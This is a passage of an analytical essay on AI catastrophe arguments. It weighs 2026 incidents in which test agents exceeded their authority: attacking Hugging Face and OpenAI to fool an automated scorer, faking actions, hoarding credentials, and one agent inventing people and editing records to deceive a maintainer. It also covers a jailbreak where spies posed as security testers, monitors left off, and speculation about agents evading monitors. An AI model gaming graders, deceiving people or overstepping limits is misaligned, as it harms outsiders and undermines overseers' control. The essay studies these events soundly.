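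Arguing that AI is dangerous for several reasons is sound when each reason has its own support and the conclusion needs only the general claim that AI is dangerous. A government could reasonably set up an office to study AI catastrophes on that basis. A minister worried about missile submarines and a biologist worried about pathogens could both vote for it without agreeing on anything else.

The umbrella claim can also support a more drastic measure, as long as the advocate counts only the risk that the measure would remove. Suppose a halt to the development of more capable AI would remove all of the risk from misaligned agents but only half of each of the other two risks, because people would still misuse existing systems and compete over them. On the original figures, the halt would lower the probability of the umbrella claim from 18.8% to 4.9%, a reduction of almost 14 points. If the critic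 is right that the misaligned-agent claim deserves only 2%, the reduction is less than 7 points, and the case for the halt is about half as strong. An advocate can acknowledge this and still think the halt is worth its drawbacks.

An advocate can sometimes answer doubts about rogue agents by pointing to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a possible, though not inescapable, dilemma in which powerful AI may take over if alignment fails, and people may misuse it catastrophically if alignment succeeds. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover if alignment fails and a 20% chance of catastrophic misuse if it succeeds. The total risk is then 20%, however likely alignment is to succeed. If a critic shows that alignment is 90% likely to succeed, rather than 50%, the estimated risk of a takeover falls from 10% to 2%, but the estimated risk of misuse rises from 10% to 18%.

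If the critic says that AI systems will do what people tell them, the advocate can fairly answer that they will then do what terrorists tell them. This answer follows from the critic's own premise, so it doesn't change the subject. But it doesn't defend the misaligned-agent claim, and it changes which remedies are worth funding. One forum participant argued that it doesn't matter which of two extinction-level dangers is worse, because there would be no second chance after either and both need attention. Both do need attention, but money and researchers are limited, and a danger with an 18% probability would normally deserve more of them than one with a 2% probability.

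How much this matters depends on how much harm the remedy does and to whom. Amodei favours some government action on AI but wants it as narrowly targeted as possible, because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. The invented law about the sealed laboratory would coerce such people. By the critic's figures, the umbrella claim has a probability of 11.6%, and the law addresses at most 2 percentage points of that. An advocate of the law has to persuade the critic that the probability for misaligned agents should be closer to 10%.

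## What has been observed of misaligned agents, misuse and structural harm

The motte-and-bailey charge assumes that the misaligned-agent claim is hard to defend and that the misuse and structural claims are easy to defend. That was reasonable when rogue agents existed mainly in thought experiments. But in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations without anyone telling them to, and a randomised trial found no clear evidence that AI helps novices do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon.

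All three claims are about catastrophes, and AI hasn't yet caused one. Anyone testing the claims has to look at steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent ignoring its limits or a company dropping a safety promise. Evidence of an early step makes a claim easier to defend, but the later steps still need an argument.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". For perhaps 30–40% of the targets this was impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended.

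Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so some of them found one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

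OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network. By 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin shutting down the tests, they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

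Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and may not have thought of this as cheating. METR's investigators reached different conclusions on both points. They found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct flag for any task, but believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

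METR classified the motives that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could cite more than one. Access to the scorer or information about it was cited by 97 agents, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 cited a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. For around 60, the main motive was understanding the scorer. OpenAI's account puts more weight on getting answers, and describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

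These counts are rough. METR's three investigators had six days to cover over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, and they didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the investigators.

There is stronger evidence that the agents recognised they were exceeding their instructions. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, and METR found none that decided the attack was part of it. One agent acknowledged that it was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

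One of the investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had invented Alex, a hypothetical system that learns to please its raters. The July agents resemble Alex more than they resemble a student who steals an answer sheet, because they aimed at the scorer. But their scheming gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were guarding against, and the flags they already had would have passed.

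### Exceeding a task's limits and seeking lasting power

An agent exceeds its authority when its developers give it a task and it uses means they ruled out. It seeks lasting power when it tries to gain or keep control that it could use after the task is over. Exceeding authority could be catastrophic by itself if the agent were working with something dangerous enough. But the takeover that critics doubt usually requires an agent that seeks lasting power.

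Most of the behavior METR found in July involved agents exceeding their authority. The agents' largest projects were ways to pass the test. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, but the ones METR found were small, obvious trials of a method for fooling the automated scorer. The agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and they wrote their intentions in reasoning that investigators could read.

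Some of the behaviour is harder to fit there. Agents gathered credentials in case they proved useful, much as Grace's second premise would predict. Some also risked failing their own tasks to collect information for "the collective". Others passed on what they knew as their own runs ended, so the shared project outlasted individual agents, although its purpose was still to beat the test. Nobody asked METR to find out whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and its inquiry stopped at 13 July, before the agents took over the research cluster.

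The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

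These percentages don't measure how the agents would behave for an ordinary customer, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had also set up some prompts wrongly, so that agents believed they couldn't solve the task by permitted means, though other agents overstepped even when they had all they needed. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

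That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The case is more worrying than the Hugging Face attack in one respect, because this agent tried to deceive people, while the agents in that attack were mostly trying to fool a scorer. But AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task, and is not yet sure when the agent understood that the people were real.

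Later disclosures include some cases where the agent's behavior less clearly served a task. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's page for such cases listed 19 by mid-October. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, and an older one involving ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

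| What the agent did | Reported by | Apparent link to its task |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it | Forlini | Served the task |
| Made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it | Forlini | Served the task |
| Tried to upload fraudulent reports while grading an evaluation | Forlini | Unclear |
| Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, but never ran them | Hindustan Times | None apparent |
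| Tried to mine cryptocurrency | Hindustan Times | None apparent |

Someone worried about agents gaining lasting power would look for cryptocurrency mining, because an agent could spend the money on anything. The email scripts also look sinister, but OpenAI suspects, though it isn't certain, that they were a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If OpenAI is right, the agent was misaligned without having any plan.

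One OpenAI case sounds even more like a bid for independence. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". That phrase would fit equally well with an agent that wanted to be free of its developers or one that deleted an instruction because it was getting in the way of a job. Knowing what the agent did after removing the obligation would help distinguish the two.

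Outsiders often can't find out why an agent did harm. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* cites a security company's list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The incident totals are not much help either. Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which also tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. That is about 340 in a month, against 59 in more than a year, so the two organisations must be counting very different things.

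The companies' own judgements are mixed. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the narrower failing again, but OpenAI considered it serious enough to give up a product launch. In the same month, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of its new model Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" in the system card, the developer's document describing a model's tests and dangers.

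Both judgements could be right, even if the two models behaved alike. An agent may overstep its instructions fairly often and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because it isn't capable enough or because people would stop it. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the rating covers only that model. Evan Hubinger, who gave the account of deceptive alignment and works at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, and says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A sceptic can fairly cite the low rating as evidence about today's agents, but Hubinger is worried about later ones.

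### What people have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case of misuse. Anthropic believed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. By the company's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. The spies overcame Claude's training to refuse by pretending to be doing legitimate security testing. They succeeded against a small number of targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have found credentials that didn't work.

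This is good evidence that malicious people can get a capable model to do most of a difficult job for them, although it comes from Anthropic alone. It is much weaker evidence that misuse will be catastrophic, because the spies were after information, and a state that wants to break into thirty organisations can hire people to do it.

Advocates who warn of mass deaths from misuse usually talk about biology. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of that worry in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attempted a series of practical tasks that stood in for work with viruses, either with help from AI chatbots or with the internet but no chatbots. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% in the group without AI.

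The percentages correspond to about four people against five, so a little chance variation could have reversed the order. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about three quarters as likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The trial is evidence against the idea that anyone with a chatbot could do an expert's laboratory work in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that AI is useless to an amateur.

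This result calls for caution mainly because the models were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer ones. A critic who cited it as proof that current models are harmless would be mistaken, like someone who judged current agents by the chatbots of 2023.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more recent and more worrying. It states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

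That statement concerns different people from those in the trial. Advice that is useless to an amateur who has never grown cells may save months of work for an organisation with money, a laboratory and trained staff. An advocate might warn that any disturbed teenager could soon make a plague, quote the June statement about well-resourced actors when a critic brings up the trial, and then go back to talking about teenagers. This would be a small motte-and-bailey within the misuse claim. It also matters for policy, because restricting public access would hinder the teenager more than it would hinder a state that can train its own models.

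The misuse claim is therefore harder to defend than either side usually assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misuse could be catastrophic, as do most of the advocates they argue with, but both sides rely mainly on the claim's plausibility. People have used AI to commit crimes, but the claim that it enables mass killing by people who couldn't otherwise manage it is as much a forecast as the claim about rogue agents.

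### Competition and jobs

The structural claim requires evidence that competition or dependence pushes people towards harm that none of them wants. A clear example is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to have as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

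The revision is hard to blame on one careless executive. A company that pauses alone loses customers and influence to rivals who may be less careful, so even someone who cared a great deal about safety could have made the same change. But the revision only removed a promise. We would have to see what companies did when stopping became urgent to know whether competition had made them unable to stop.

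In August 2026 several AI companies paused some of their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, which it says caused significant cost and delay. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI imposed a further pause in September after another agent got round its internet restrictions. Hindustan Times overlooks these pauses when it remarks that AI companies call for slowing down but never seem to follow through.

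These pauses are evidence against a fatalistic version of the structural claim, that competition prevents any company from stopping, but only weak evidence against a milder version. The companies stopped after agents had attacked outsiders, most of the known pauses lasted only weeks, and each company had an obvious interest in repairing its own security. Stronger evidence would be a company stopping for a year before anything went wrong, while a rival caught up.

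Evidence about dependence is thinner, and most of it concerns work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in an August update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused. Programming, for example, is highly exposed to AI, but software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut back when borrowing became expensive. Comparing employers in the same line of work that adopted AI at different times would help show whether hiring of young people fell soon after each employer adopted it.

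Even if AI explains the whole gap, a shortage of first jobs in some occupations is far from a catastrophe. It harms the people looking for those jobs, and it might appear early in gradual disempowerment, which depends on most people losing the bargaining power that their work gives them. But it would also be likely if AI were only changing which skills employers pay for, as earlier technologies did.

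### One attack under three headings

An advocate could cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence of misaligned agents, misuse or structural harm, and the choice affects what people will think should happen next.

The July attack fits most naturally under misalignment. Shah and colleagues' test is whether the system knew it was acting against its developer's wishes, and many of the July agents wrote that they were going beyond what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI says that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training had reinforced them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the speakers at the Munk Debate, gives a similar explanation in an essay that Forlini quotes. He says that if the scoring program misses the cheating and rewards it, the agent becomes more likely to cheat again. Treating the attack as misalignment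 suggests changes in training. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, instead of looking for a way round it.

The July attack shows what a malicious person might be able to do with similar agents, though it wasn't itself misuse, since nobody at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face broken into. OpenAI warns that many other models will soon match these capabilities, and that others may use them deliberately as they become more widely available. That concern supports better defences at companies like Hugging Face, and perhaps limits on who can run the most capable models. But a criminal might have found these agents unreliable too, because they ignored the instructions of the company that made them and were easily drawn into one another's projects.

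OpenAI's conduct as an organisation falls under structural harm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May a team noticed agents using a message board, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what it meant. OpenAI had also left its monitoring system off for these tests. It believes that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also believes that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made these measurements itself afterwards, and METR did not check them.

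Zwetsloot and Dafoe count a cause as structural if the risk would have been about the same had one party behaved differently. There is some reason to think that was true here. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models reached real systems during tests that it had mistakenly connected to the internet, and AISI says the settings behind its own incident were common practice. This suggests that the whole field tested agents in a flawed way and therefore needs shared standards and rules on reporting.

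It is less clear that competition caused the fault. AISI, a government body that sells no product and has no competitors, also gave powerful agents open internet access without watching them closely. It says it had once judged the risk acceptable and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same slowness could explain OpenAI's failure. To blame competition, one would want evidence that somebody at OpenAI left the monitors off to save time or money that the company needed to keep up with its rivals.

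According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That seems right, because the attack could harm outsiders only if the agents were willing to cheat and the sandbox was too weak to contain them. An advocate may therefore use the attack to support both the misaligned-agent claim and a structural claim about careless testing. But it would be wrong to count these as separate reasons for alarm, because there was only one attack.

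### The return to rogue agents

By the autumn of 2026, rogue agents were again at the centre of the argument about AI. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said that its models' abilities now made loss-of-control incidents possible. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long worried about the control of AI, told a conference in Delhi in November that significant loss of control was already happening. The leaders of Finland and Norway proposed that countries ban AI systems that fail safety and control tests. A critic might say that advocates had kept to more easily defended claims (the motte) until the criticism stopped, and were now returning to the bolder ones (the bailey).

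That accusation fails because the advocates bring new support with them, although it supports a narrower claim than the old one. The 2026 evidence shows that capable agents, given hard tasks and loose safeguards, will sometimes knowingly exceed their authority, help one another do it, and harm outsiders. Someone who had predicted this in 2020 would deserve credit, and critics who called it science fiction should admit they were wrong.

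The old claim also requires agents that have aims outlasting their tasks, can hide those aims from the people watching, and can keep control once those people respond. The evidence for lasting aims is mixed. Agents have lied to outsiders and faked records for a scorer, but investigators have mostly been able to read what they were trying to do. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent good at hiding its aims would leave little for investigators to find. As for keeping control, OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them, but their unauthorised messages had begun in May, and an alert did not lead the company to the whole operation until 19 July.

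An advocate can extrapolate from what happened in July, when the agents pooled their efforts, faked records and took over part of the company that was testing them. A later group might use the same abilities to keep a hidden copy of itself running inside an AI company, interfere with the monitors and recruit newer models. Each step is a larger version of something agents have already done, which makes the story less speculative than it was when Cotra wrote about Alex.

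The extrapolation is better supported for agents' abilities than for their aims. Agents will very probably get better at breaking into computers, but that doesn't show that they will try to stay there once the test is over. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that ordinary precautions can still work. A careful maintainer stopped AISI's agent, and OpenAI believes that the monitors it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have caught the July attack early. But some precautions depend on AI systems that have themselves misbehaved. The model that graded the agent behind the hospital data download didn't consistently mark the agent's behaviour as wrong, and the agent that tried to upload fraudulent reports in October was itself a grader.

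An experiment could help separate the two claims. Developers could give agents an impossible task together with an easy, well-rewarded way to report that it is impossible. If the agents reported the problem and stopped, the behaviour of 2026 would look largely like a product of badly designed tasks and rewards. If some kept collecting credentials after they had nothing left to gain on the task, the old claim would have much better support than it has now. The July attack can't settle this, because the agents believed until the end that they hadn't yet passed.

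The phrase "loss of control" makes it easy to confuse a claim about a past incident with one about humanity's future. Russell applied it to agents that took over some of OpenAI's computers for a few days. In the same speech, he asked how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. A panel of scientists at the United Nations uses the phrase for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, which could describe either case. A listener can agree that OpenAI lost control in July without agreeing that humanity is about to lose it.

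The difference matters for the invented law about the sealed laboratory. The critic at the public meeting assumed that the seal would hold, and what happened in July gives good reason to doubt that. It therefore supports stronger isolation, constant monitoring and outside inspection. It gives much less support to the law's actual demand, proof that the agent has no hidden aims, because the July agents wrote their aims down.
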